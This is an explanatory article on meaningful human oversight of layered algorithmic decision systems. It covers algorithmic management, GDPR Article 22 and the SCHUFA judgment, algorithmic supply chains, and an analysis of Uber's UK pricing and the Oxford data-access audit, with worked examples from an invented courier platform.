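# Meaningful human oversight of layered algorithmic decision systems

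## Layered decision systems and the people around them

A layered decision system is a chain of data collection, scoring, decision rules and feedback in which each step takes the previous step's output as given. Such chains set the price of a taxi ride, choose which courier gets a delivery, suspend workers' accounts and sort customers' complaints. Several companies may each run part of a chain, and a person may be involved at only one step or at none. Human oversight means monitoring such a system and intervening to prevent or correct harmful outputs. This is hard in a chain because someone who monitors one step may have little influence over the others.

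Many of these chains manage workers. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers. In *The New Architecture of Control*, a student article in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*, Wu traces the term to a 2015 study of Uber and Lyft by Min Kyung Lee and three colleagues. The practice has since spread well beyond ride-hailing platforms. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. Its *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) counts any software that fully or partly automates what human managers traditionally did. According to an OECD policy brief on the survey, 90% of managers in the United States said their firms had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40% in Japan. The definition is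 broad enough to include scheduling software, which helps explain the high figures. Tools that penalise poor performance were much less common, at 14% across all six countries.

### The four layers

Wu models algorithmic management as four layers: data, model, decision and feedback. This division is useful for analysis because it separates what each layer receives from what it passes on, but a real platform's software may not be divided the same way.

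The data layer takes in raw records such as timestamps, location traces, customer ratings and the share of job offers that a worker accepts. It removes errors, puts the records into a common format and extracts the standardised variables that later stages need. The model layer turns those variables into estimates, such as a forecast of demand, a predicted travel time or a risk score. The decision layer uses the estimates to select an action that fits goals the company has already set, for instance short waiting times or an even spread of work. Workers and customers encounter this action as, for example, a job offer, a price or a suspended account. The feedback layer delivers the action and records what people do next, including whether they accept the job and how long it takes them. These records return to the data layer as new input.

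Keeping the layers separate lets engineers replace one part without rebuilding the rest, and the decision rules never have to process raw data. Wu compares the decision layer to restaurant chefs, who cook with whatever ingredients arrive without needing to know where they came from. But a chef can notice spoiled ingredients, while a rule that receives a risk score of 64 can't check the records behind it, so it handles a mistaken 64 exactly as it would a correct one.

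Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) describe a similar chain mathematically in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. Let θ be the trait that matters for the decision, such as a borrower's real ability to repay a loan. The system does not measure θ directly, so it uses observable features x, which are imperfect proxies for it. A function f, learned from past data, turns the features into a prediction ŷ = f(x) of some outcome y, here whether the borrower repays. A decision rule h then turns the prediction into a decision d. In a fully automated system, h is usually a threshold, with d = 1 if and only if ŷ ≥ ȳ, where ȳ is the cut-off. All the code can therefore run as intended and the decision can still be wrong, because x is a poor proxy for θ, f predicts badly, or somebody set the cut-off in the wrong place.

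The chain becomes a loop once its decisions affect its later inputs. In a review of 24 papers, Pagan and colleagues found five kinds of loop, which differ in what the decision changes:

- who remains in the population, as when non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them;
- people's actual traits, as when recommended news shifts a reader's opinions;
- their recorded features, as when repaying a loan raises a credit score;
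- the outcome itself, as when a high interest rate makes default more likely;
- the data from which the model learns.

The loop through the training data matters most for oversight. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so a model that wrongly rejects good borrowers produces no evidence of the mistake. The same review found that loops can also reduce a bias.

None of this requires machine learning. Wu gives examples of plain if-then rules that do a manager's work: if a worker's acceptance rate falls below a set percentage, show that worker fewer jobs; if the customer rating drops below a set value, start a suspension. A learning system might instead keep adjusting how often each worker's name comes up. The worker can lose jobs either way, and Wu concludes that the technique is unimportant for the control of labour. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*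 (2024), or Platform Work Directive, likewise covers systems that take or support decisions "by electronic means" when those decisions significantly affect people who work through platforms, and its definition does not mention artificial intelligence. The technique does matter when someone asks for the reasons behind a decision, because a written rule is far easier to read than a large statistical model.

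Uber's ride-hailing service, as Wu describes it, combines several such chains. A rider's request starts a search for nearby drivers. An allocation model ranks them by distance, traffic, predicted trip length, local demand and their past acceptance of offers, and the app offers the trip in that order. Separate formulas set the rider's fare and the driver's pay. After the trip, the platform updates the driver's acceptance, cancellation and rating figures over a rolling window of recent activity, and drivers who fall below set thresholds may lose access to desirable trips. Fraud detection runs in parallel and can restrict an account. A driver's acceptance rate therefore influences which offers they receive, and their responses to those offers change the rate.

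### The people and organisations in the chain

The decision subject is the person whose price, work, account or claim the system decides. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system to make those decisions, whether or not it built the system. A software supplier builds or runs part of the chain for the deployer, such as an identity check or a fraud score. A large platform can supply its own software, while a small one may depend on many suppliers. The reviewer is the person the deployer assigns to check, approve or override the system's outputs. The European Union's directive on platform work also covers intermediaries, which are firms in a subcontracting chain between platform and worker, so a courier may have no direct contract with the company whose software assigns the deliveries.

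The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. Reviewers can have two different roles. A gatekeeper must act before a decision takes effect, so if she does nothing, the decision subject keeps the account or job at stake. A monitor watches a running system and may step in, but if he does nothing, the decision stands. Engineers often call these arrangements "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", respectively. When a monitor is overloaded, errors go through by default. Gatekeeping gives some protection because errors need approval, but an overloaded gatekeeper may approve everything without looking. Her involvement is then a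 token review, which exists on paper but has no real chance of changing the outcome.

The European Union's directive on platform work requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee automated decisions, give them the authority to override those decisions, and protect them from dismissal for doing so. It also requires that a human make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or to do something equally detrimental.

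Human review may come too late to prevent harm. Wu describes Uber's fraud controls as often including a human in the loop, but the system may suspend an account while the review is pending, so the driver can be out of work before anyone has examined the case. Some organisations check only a sample of decisions after the fact. The EDPS accepts this as a practical method where volumes are high, but warns that the harm may already have happened and that errors outside the sample may go unnoticed.

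Even a reviewer who makes the final decision relies on material that the chain has prepared. The EDPS points out that a recommendation on a screen can be the result of automated steps that have already determined which data are relevant and what follows from them. In the notation of Pagan and colleagues, the automated rule uses only the prediction ŷ, whereas a human decision-maker can also use z, information from outside the system, such as a phone call to the worker or knowledge of a local road closure. A reviewer who has only the score can do little more than apply the threshold again by hand.

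### Why people cannot see how the system reached a result

Discussions of algorithmic opacity often start from three causes that Jenna Burrell identified in 2016. A company may deliberately keep a system secret for commercial reasons, people may lack the technical knowledge to understand it, or the model may be so complex that its mathematics matches no human way of reasoning and even experts struggle with it. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) apply these categories to whole decision processes as well as to models. As an example of secrecy, they cite an Australian case in which an applicant could not obtain information about how a system calculated rental subsidies because the third-party software counted as protected intellectual property.

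The obvious remedies are disclosure for secrecy, expert help for a lack of knowledge, and a simpler model or an explanation tool for complexity. Even if all of these succeed, the outcome could still be obscure, because steps that are each understandable alone may combine into a result that nobody can account for. Suppose three companies each contribute a one-line rule. Any adult could follow the whole chain if they saw all three rules, but no one has them all in one place.

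*Decision Provenance* (2018) pointed out that the data flows between systems, often across organisational boundaries, tend to be invisible. More recent work gives reasons why this problem grows with the length of the chain. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that every organisational boundary adds trade secrets, information gaps and missing documents, which make the whole system harder to interpret. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) notes that each party usually has only a limited view of the components, and that components can influence one another through loops and repeated calls. When they do, even a complete set of manuals may not explain why a person got a particular result, so somebody has to trace the case through every step.

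This kind of opacity overlaps with secrecy when companies withhold their part of the chain from each other. It can also be unintentional. Cobbe and colleagues call it "unwitting opacity" when the people who design and run a system do not think to record the relevant parts of the process. They also warn that too much information, or information in the wrong form, can obscure a process as effectively as too little, so indiscriminate disclosure would not solve the problem.

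Deployers also have trouble understanding these systems. In the OECD survey, 28% of managers whose firms use algorithmic management said it was unclear who was accountable when a decision was wrong, and 27% said they could not follow the logic of the tools' decisions or recommendations. These figures do not show whether the cause was a complex model, a secretive supplier or a chain that nobody had an overview of.

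### An invented courier platform

A hypothetical courier platform, with invented figures, shows how these parts fit together. The platform has 10,000 couriers, whose phones transmit their location while they work. The data layer records every gap in the signal. The platform treats gaps as a possible sign of fraud because couriers may interrupt the signal to fake their location. In the model layer, software from an outside supplier converts the gaps into a fraud score from 0 to 100. The platform's decision rules use only this score.

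| Fraud score | Couriers | What happens | Role of a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 100 | 100 | Possible deactivation (suspension or closure of the account, which ends access to work) | A reviewer decides |
| 60 to 79 | 500 | The system lowers the courier's priority for job offers, without notice | None |
| 0 to 59 | 9,400 | Nothing | None |

The couriers are the decision subjects and the platform is the deployer. The reviewer is a gatekeeper for 100 of the people the score affects. The other 500 have no gatekeeper or monitor, so five out of six adverse outcomes begin without anyone looking at them. The cut-offs also have an odd effect on procedural fairness, because a courier who scores 80 faces the heavier penalty but has a person review the case first, while a courier who scores 79 gets less work without any review.

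One of the 500 couriers has an old phone and delivers in a district of tall buildings. Her signal drops several times a day, and her score is 64. The record of the gaps is accurate. The supplier's score may fairly reflect how often such gaps accompanied fraud in the past. The rule applies its cut-off correctly, and the dispatch software then ranks her below other couriers, as instructed. An engineer who checked any one step would find no error in it. The courier has received no notice and may attribute the lost work to a slow week.

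The feedback layer does little to correct this. The reviewer's findings show whether couriers with scores of 80 or more committed fraud, but nobody investigates those who score between 60 and 79. If 400 of those 500 were honest, no record in the system would show it. Some may leave for lack of work, and the platform would then lose its chance to find out.

The platform could truthfully say that a human makes every decision to deactivate a courier. Whether the unannounced loss of priority also counts as a decision depends on data protection and labour law. The reviewer has no say over the supplier's treatment of signal gaps, the cut-off at 60 or the ranking of job offers. What would a person have to see, understand and be able to change to oversee this system meaningfully?

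## Where in the chain the decision is made

Many legal safeguards cover a decision but not everything that leads up to it. Who must review or explain the decision therefore depends on which step in the chain counts as the decision. On the invented courier platform, it might be the supplier's calculation of a fraud score, the platform's choice of 60 as a cut-off, the change in a courier's priority, or each later job offer that goes to somebody else. A human reviewer at one of these steps could satisfy the law or be irrelevant to it, depending on how the law is read.

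### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the best-known safeguard of this type. Its first paragraph gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the effects are serious enough. Three conditions must hold:

- there is a decision about a person;
- it rests solely on automated processing of personal data, which includes profiling, meaning the automated use of such data to evaluate someone;
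- it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

An explanatory recital in the regulation's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention. Article 22(2) allows such decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. Safeguards still apply, such as a right to contest the decision.

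Deployers can try to avoid Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, by putting a person at the end of the chain. The EU's data protection authorities limited this option in guidance adopted in 2018, under which token human oversight does not count. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a think tank, likewise concluded from European case law that "solely automated" processing can sometimes include human involvement. A decision therefore remains within Article 22 after a token review but falls outside it if the reviewer has real discretion, at least when the reviewer's approval is the decision.

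The GDPR does not define "decision". Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, argue that the term should cover recommendations and other measures that lead to a particular outcome for someone, even when a person takes the last step. The related recital states that a decision "may include a measure", which suggests that legislators meant more than formal rulings. Davis and Schwemer also appeal to the article's purpose. They consider it absurd that a company could escape the rule by adding a person whose presence made no difference.

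A broad reading does not seem to make the word "solely" redundant, even though most human decisions now have some automated step behind them. The word would still exclude something if courts applied it separately to each step that might count as a decision. A score that software calculates alone would qualify, but one that an analyst reaches by judgement would not. It is harder to know which steps should count, because a chain contains many small automated ones. Davis and Schwemer start from a description by the legal scholar Lee Bygrave, who treats a decision as adopting an attitude, opinion or stance towards a person and distinguishes it from steps that merely prepare or support one. By that test, the record of a courier's signal gaps is preparation, while a fraud score of 64 looks more like an opinion about her.

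### Five complications in multi-stage systems

Reuben Binns and Michael Veale named the problem of locating the decision. Their *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021) examined how Article 22 applies to systems that combine manual and automated stages, and identified five complications.

Staff may review most people's cases but not everyone's. Suppose a delivery company's software rejects customer complaints that lack a photograph, and staff read the rest. Customers who send no photograph receive a solely automated decision, even though the company can truthfully say that people handle its complaints. Anyone who assesses the process as a whole would miss these automated decisions.

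It may also be unclear which step counts as the decision. In January a manager sets a rule that couriers with a score of 60 or more get fewer offers, and in June the software applies it to one courier. If the decision is the manager's rule, a human made it, though without knowing anything about this courier. If the decision is the reduction in the courier's offers in June, no human took part.

Some automated steps harm only a few people, but harm them severely. Suppose a company runs an automated identity check on 10,000 couriers each morning, using a photograph, and it locks ten of them out of work. Binns and Veale ask whether the significance of such a step depends on what it could do to people or only on what it did. If potential effects count, all 10,000 couriers are protected from the start, and the company must justify the check before using it. If only realised effects count, the ten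 couriers gain protection when they lose their work, and the company can't know beforehand who they will be.

Early automated steps can rule out results before a person gets involved. A human dispatcher may choose freely among five couriers for a well-paid job, but if software drew up that shortlist from 200 couriers, she never had the chance to choose any of the other 195.

Earlier steps can influence a decision even when they leave every option open, and a focus on the last step can distract from that influence. Mireille Hildebrandt's review for *Jotwell* (2022) mentions automated estimates of what a customer is willing to pay, which may inform human decisions about insurance, housing and credit. As usually read, Article 22 does not cover such an estimate, because a person makes the final decision. Yet an insurance agent who sees a suggested premium of €900 will probably choose a figure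 close to it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, makes this more likely.

The five complications overlap in practice, and Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could find a reading of Article 22 that would be clear, fair and consistent across many realistic systems. The article's all-or-nothing scope adds to the difficulty, because a step just outside it gets none of the article's special safeguards and is subject only to the GDPR's general rules, such as the need for a legal basis and transparency. The EU's directive on platform work avoids part of the problem by also covering decision support.

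### How many errors a single reviewer can reach

The invented courier platform shows how the reviewer's place in the chain limits the number of errors they can correct. Suppose 30% of the couriers in each penalised band are honest and were scored wrongly. Of the 100 couriers who score 80 or more, 30 are honest, and a perfect reviewer would clear all of them. Of the 500 who score between 60 and 79, 150 are honest, but nobody reviews their cases. Even a perfect reviewer would therefore correct only 30 of the 180 errors, or one in six.

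A short formula shows why better reviewing can't raise this figure. Let R be the number of people whose cases get a review, U the number whom the system penalises without one, e the error rate in both groups, and s the share of errors that the reviewer catches. The share of all errors that the reviewer corrects is

s·e·R / (e·R + e·U) = s·R / (R + U).

The error rate cancels out, so with R = 100 and U = 500 the share is at most one sixth, whether the score is wrong in 5% of cases or in 50%. Training the reviewer further can only raise s, and the one-sixth limit already assumes a perfect reviewer (s = 1). To raise that limit, the platform would have to review more couriers or penalise fewer of them without a review.

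Assuming equal error rates probably overstates the share of errors the reviewer corrects. If the score works at all, 65 is weaker evidence of fraud than 90, so mistakes should be more common in the lower band. If 400 of the 500 couriers in that band were honest, the reviewer would correct 30 of the 430 errors, or about 7%.

However, this count weights all errors equally, although losing an account is worse than losing priority. If a wrongful deactivation does five times as much harm as a wrongful demotion, the 30 errors in the upper band would do as much harm as the 150 in the lower one, and the reviewer prevents half of the total. The platform could reasonably defend placing the reviewer there on this basis, but it would have more trouble defending its failure to notify the other 500.

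The 100 possible deactivations fall outside Article 22(1) if the review is real and the reviewer's approval is the decision. The 500 demotions involve no human, so they are solely automated, and Article 22(1) covers them if a lower priority affects a courier significantly, for example because she loses much of her income. The demoted couriers may therefore have the stronger legal claim, but they do not know that they have been demoted.

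### The SCHUFA judgment

In its first case on Article 22, C-634/21, decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered where in the chain the decision was made. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other companies. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency what data it held and how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

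OQ complained to Hesse's data protection authority. When it declined to act, OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision. The Court of Justice held that it was, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

The Court considered each condition of Article 22(1). It read "decision" broadly, as Davis and Schwemer had expected a few months earlier, and held that the term can include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA's scoring was clearly profiling. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases, so the score significantly affected applicants even though the banks, not SCHUFA, refused the loans.

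The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have no special duties for the score. The applicant could not demand from SCHUFA the additional information that the GDPR requires about automated decisions, and the bank would generally not have it. The Court also held that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected has not invoked it. Scholars had disagreed about this.

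The judgment does not specify how strongly a company must draw on a score for the score itself to count as a decision. On the invented platform, every score from 60 to 79 automatically leads to a lower priority, so the supplier's score could itself be a decision if the loss of work is significant. The reviewed cases are less clear because a perfect reviewer would depart from the score in 30 cases out of 100, and the judgment does not establish whether following a score 70% of the time counts as drawing strongly on it.

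The decision is even harder to locate in chains with several scores. Suppose a platform demotes couriers when the average of three suppliers' scores reaches 60, and one courier has scores of 50, 60 and 75. The average is 61.7. Each supplier can truthfully argue that its score alone did not cause the demotion, but if any one of the scores had been six points lower, the courier would have kept her priority. If the platform instead demoted couriers when any single score reached 80, a supplier's score would be decisive only for the couriers whom it alone flagged, and the supplier couldn't tell which couriers those were. One company's score may also be an input to another's, in which case the first, the second or both might count as the decision.

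Other rulings have also looked beyond the last step. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) recounts that, eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal classed several processes at the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola as automated decisions, including the calculation of fraud scores. In February 2025 the Court of Justice decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to assess her. If the credit agency claims that this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests. The ruling helps people who already know which company produced their score, but it leaves open how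 to divide a chain with several scores into decisions.

### The proposed reform of Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Its version replaced the opening right not to be subject to automated decisions with rules on when a company may make them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that this moved away from a general ban. The Commission also wanted to clarify that, under the exception for contracts, automation could count as necessary even if a person could make the same decision.

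The Council of the EU, which represents the governments of the member states, has been more cautious. *Assessment of the first draft*, published by the digital rights network EDRi in March 2026, reported that the Council's first compromise text appeared to have dropped the restructuring of Article 22. A later draft, dated 21 May (Council of the EU, 2026), amended the article but restored the right as its opening words. A recital in that draft kept the Commission's point that a company is not barred from automating a decision just because a human could make it. *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from the Council's presidency dated 11 June, did not include automated decisions in its list of the main GDPR simplifications.

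The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. The newspaper's summary mentions no change to Article 22, but this is weak evidence of the exact wording. Article 22 remains in force as it stands until both institutions adopt a new text.

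For layered systems, the dispute over whether Article 22 should read as a ban or as a permission matters less than it might seem. The protection in the May draft still applies to "a decision based solely on automated processing", and the draft does not define "decision", so courts would continue to use SCHUFA to determine where the decision is made.

### Algorithmic supply chains

SCHUFA involved one credit agency and one lender, but many systems depend on more companies. In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh use the term "algorithmic supply chain" for a group of organisations that produce, deploy and use a system together, linked by data flows. Each participant has what they call an accountability horizon, beyond which it cannot see who else is involved or what they do.

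The horizon is short because most relationships in the chain involve only two parties. The hypothetical platform has a contract with the supplier of the fraud score, but not with the data company that may have sold the supplier examples of past fraud. The data company may not know that anyone uses its records to rank couriers. Each company can question its own suppliers and customers, but depends on their willingness to share what they know about the rest of the chain.

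Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe how knowledge is divided along AI supply chains. The developer of a model knows its weaknesses but not how others will use it. Companies in the middle adapt the model to a particular purpose, often with less technical expertise than the developer. The organisation that uses the adapted model understands its own purpose best but may not know about faults that others have already found. Reed and colleagues add that a supplier may not realise it has created a risk.

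Disclosure can't reveal a risk that no company has noticed. Suppose the fraud score's supplier designed it to select cases for human investigation and therefore accepted many false alarms. The platform uses the same score to demote 500 couriers without an investigation. The supplier's design is sensible for its intended purpose, and the platform's rule would be sensible if the score were more accurate. To notice the conflict, someone would need to know both that the supplier assumed people would investigate the flagged cases and that the platform demotes couriers without investigating.

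These relationships are also difficult to reconstruct from outside. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched public documents for links between organisations that develop, supply or use AI. They started with 36 model developers and found about 9,700 organisations in more than 13,000 documents. They describe the result as a network rather than a line, because two companies can supply each other and user data can flow back to improve a supplier's model. The map omits private deals and is most complete around the large developers, so it is least likely to include a small company that supplies a fraud score to a courier platform.

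A decision subject usually sees less of the chain than the companies do. After the SCHUFA judgment, a courier could in principle ask the supplier why it gave her a score of 64. But she deals only with the platform, and unless the platform tells her, she has no reason to think the supplier exists.

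## How algorithmic pricing hides the reasons for a price

The reasons for a price can be hard to trace even when one company runs the whole chain. A ride-hailing customer sees one amount, the driver sees another, and neither amount shows what went into it. Three different practices may lie behind them:

- Demand-based pricing changes the price with conditions such as the time of day, the traffic and the number of people who want the service.
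- Individualised pricing uses personal data to set a price for a particular person, for example by estimating the most a customer would pay or the least a worker would accept.
- Decoupled pricing calculates the customer's price and the worker's pay separately, so the platform's share varies from job to job.

A company can use one of these practices without the others. A taxi firm that raises its fares on rainy nights may still pay its drivers 75% of every fare. But the practices are hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose the invented courier platform offers a courier £6 for a delivery on Monday and £5 for the same delivery on Tuesday. Her screen shows £5 whether demand has fallen, the software has learned that she rarely refuses, or the platform is keeping more of the customer's payment.

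### How Uber's London pricing changed

Uber's first UK fares depended on the trip's distance and duration, and the company kept a fixed percentage, initially 20% and later 25% (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025, *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*). Drivers who knew the rates could check their pay with a calculator, and a higher fare always meant higher pay.

In October 2020, Uber began showing UK drivers an estimated payment before they accepted a trip. According to Uber's *Your Guide to Upfront Pricing* (2025), the estimate was still based on factors such as distance, duration and time of day, with a surcharge at busy times.

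Uber removed the link between fare and pay from drivers' receipts before removing it from the calculation. In December 2021 the High Court ruled that London's private hire operators must contract directly with their passengers. From March 2022, Uber charged the rider and paid the driver separately, and it removed both the fare and its own fee from the receipts. Drivers' effective pay rates did not change at first. Under the company's example rates, a five-mile trip of 20 minutes had previously cost the rider £10.80, of which the driver kept £8.10 after Uber's 25% fee. The new terms listed lower rates that also came to £8.10, but the driver no longer saw the £10.80 fare.

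Uber then changed the calculation in London at the start of February 2023. Its guide mentions new factors, including the distance to the pick-up point and how busy the destination is. A driver may get more for a trip with a distant pick-up and less for a short trip when many other drivers are nearby. Since the change, the fare and the driver's pay have varied independently. Drivers can't work out Uber's share of a particular fare, because the app doesn't show them the fare and Uber forbids them to ask passengers about it. Around the end of 2024, Uber began to show each driver a weekly average of its share.

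TaxiPoint's *Uber reveals that service fees can reach up to 49%* (2025) reported that Uber's new driver terms allow a service fee of between 3% and 49% per ride. These terms apply outside London, according to TaxiPoint's *DEVASTATING IMPACT*.

### The dispute over personal data

Uber has named some of the inputs to its prices, such as traffic, the predicted route and the number of people requesting or offering rides. When Computer Weekly published *Uber introduces dynamic pricing algorithm in London*, Uber had not disclosed exactly which data the algorithm uses. Binns and colleagues add to the list the probability that the driver or passenger will cancel, and note that other factors remain undisclosed.

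The drivers' union feared that the software would use personal profiles to find people willing to work for less. Uber told Computer Weekly it was "categorically false" that the algorithm used personal data or profiling. James Farrar, the union's general secretary, replied that personal data include any information about an identifiable person, such as location and past trips.

The two sides were partly arguing about definitions. If pay depends on the distance to the pick-up point, the calculation must use the driver's location, but it does not necessarily predict how little the driver would accept. The probability of cancellation is also ambiguous. Software could estimate it from the trip alone, since drivers may cancel distant pick-ups more often, or from a particular driver's history. Only the second method would profile the driver, and the input's name does not show which method Uber uses.

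On a call with investors in February 2024, Uber's chief executive described "targeting of different trips to different drivers" based on their preferences or "behavioral patterns". Computer Weekly's *Uber CEO denies pricing algorithm uses 'behavioural patterns'* reported that he denied such patterns affect prices. Both statements could be true if Uber uses behaviour to decide who gets an offer but not how much it pays. A driver who receives mostly poor offers would lose income either way.

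Critics suspect that platforms go further and pay each worker as little as that worker will accept. *Why Gig Platform Wage Theft is a Governance Crisis* (Sathuluri, 2026) describes a system that calculates this amount from acceptance rates, response times and location history. Uber has some of the data such a system would need. Drivers who obtained their records learned that the company logs how long they wait and how many rides they reject, according to Swissinfo's *'I'll be AI's worst nightmare'*. But these records do not show that Uber uses the data to set pay.

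In September 2026 Worker Info Exchange International, a group that campaigns for platform workers' data rights, filed a collective action in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven countries. It argues that Uber's pay and job allocation systems make automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, TaxiPoint reported. Uber rejects the allegations. The Insider's *Водители Uber подали в суд первый в своем роде иск* describes a London driver who was offered £23 for a job while a colleague was offered £27. The driver blames his habit of accepting cheap trips. Uber attributes such gaps to GPS data, dynamic pricing, promotions and tests, not to a driver's past behaviour.

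A single pair of offers cannot settle this, because the two phones may have been in different places or different test groups. Comparing many simultaneous offers for the same jobs, sent to drivers in the same place with different acceptance histories, would provide stronger evidence.

The case also raises the question of which step counts as the decision. A difference of £4 on one trip is small, but over 20 trips a week it adds up to £80. Drivers may therefore find it easier to show a significant effect if the court considers the pay system as a whole rather than each offer separately.

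### The Oxford audit

The most detailed evidence on Uber's UK pricing comes from Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford. They worked for two years with Worker Info Exchange and used the right of access in data protection law, which lets people demand a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. A total of 258 drivers volunteered their records, which covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

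Uber typically answered a request with 40 to 45 files. The files included customer fares that the app hides from drivers, but no trip ID shared across them, so the researchers used timestamps to match payments to trips. They could not calculate Uber's share for the year starting in February 2022, because the field that had contained the customer's fare no longer did.

The results on pay depend on what counts as working time. Uber counts the time drivers spend travelling to a passenger and carrying them, while an employment tribunal had also counted the time they spend logged in and waiting for a job. The table compares average hourly pay in the year before and the year after the new pricing, adjusted for inflation but before deducting costs such as fuel and insurance. The percentages are calculated from these averages.

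| Definition of working time | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time logged in and available | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Only time on the way to or carrying a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Dividing the first row by the second suggests that drivers spent about 60% of their available time on jobs before the change and 53% after it. Most of the fall in hourly pay therefore came from longer waiting, which Uber's definition leaves out. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for their next job than carrying passengers.

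Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Those who kept or improved their hourly pay tended to accept a slightly larger share of their offers. This does not fit a simple theory in which the system punishes drivers for accepting too readily. But drivers who accept more often also spend less time waiting, so their hourly pay could hide a lower price per trip.

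Uber's mean take rate, the share of the customer's payment that it keeps, stayed at 25%, but the median rose to 29%. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, while on others it paid the driver more than the customer had paid. It tended to keep a larger share of the fare on more expensive trips. What Uber kept after paying drivers rose 38%, from £8.47 for each hour drivers spent on trips between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. These amounts are not profit, because Uber has other costs. They also appear not to be adjusted for inflation, which would account for part of the increase.

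The researchers also tested whether past experience still helped to predict pay. They trained statistical models on one year's trips, using more than 60 variables such as distance and time of day, and tested them on another year's. They scored the predictions using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 for 2022, but a model trained on 2022 trips scored −54 for 2023. Binns and colleagues conclude that drivers' accumulated knowledge may no longer help them.

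Some other results weaken this conclusion. A model trained on 2017 data scored 0.79 for 2023, and one trained on 2019 data scored 0.83 for 2024. If the new pricing had made all earlier patterns useless, these older models should have failed too. The extreme score may partly reflect something unusual in the 2022 records, since Uber changed some of its data fields that year. A model trained on 2023 data scored 0.89 for 2024, so pay under the new system is also far from random. Drivers may eventually learn the new pattern, although no individual driver has the pooled records that the models used.

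The audit has other limits. The volunteers were a small part of the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and drivers with complaints may have been more likely to join. There was no comparison group. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed over the period, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of the new pricing on pay, waiting or predictability. According to Uber's guide, areas outside London already had the new pricing by January 2023, so some of the "before" data may come from drivers who were already on it, though most of the drivers worked in London. The finding that take rates vary from trip to trip is more secure, because a fixed 25% commission could not have produced that variation.

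According to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), Uber said it did not recognise the figures. It said its UK drivers had earned more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from a year earlier, and that they receive a weekly summary of how fares are divided. But total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if more drivers are working. For example, 100 drivers who earn £500 each make £50,000 together, while 120 drivers who earn £450 each for the same hours make £54,000.

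### Why an average take rate conceals individual prices

The take rate is t = (P − W) / P, where P is the customer's payment and W is the worker's pay. Suppose the invented courier platform charges £20 for each of two deliveries and pays the courier £15 for one and £10 for the other. The take rates are 25% and 50%, but the platform reports an average of 37.5%, which applies to neither delivery. The courier can't tell from the average which job was the worse deal.

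An average of take rates can also misstate how much money the platform keeps. Suppose it passes on the whole of a £10 payment but keeps £20 of a £40 payment. The take rates are 0% and 50%, with an average of 25%, yet the platform has kept £20 out of £50, or 40%. In general,

share of all payments kept = average take rate + Cov(t, P) / average payment.

The covariance, Cov(t, P), is positive when take rates tend to be higher on expensive jobs. In this example it is £3.75, which is 15% of the average payment of £25, so it adds 15 percentage points to the average take rate of 25%. This is how Uber's revenue per hour could grow faster than fares while its mean take rate stayed the same.

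Jobs on which the platform loses money can pull the mean take rate below the typical one. For example, five jobs with invented take rates of −15%, 29%, 29%, 35% and 47% have a median of 29% but a mean of 25%, the same two averages that the Oxford team found.

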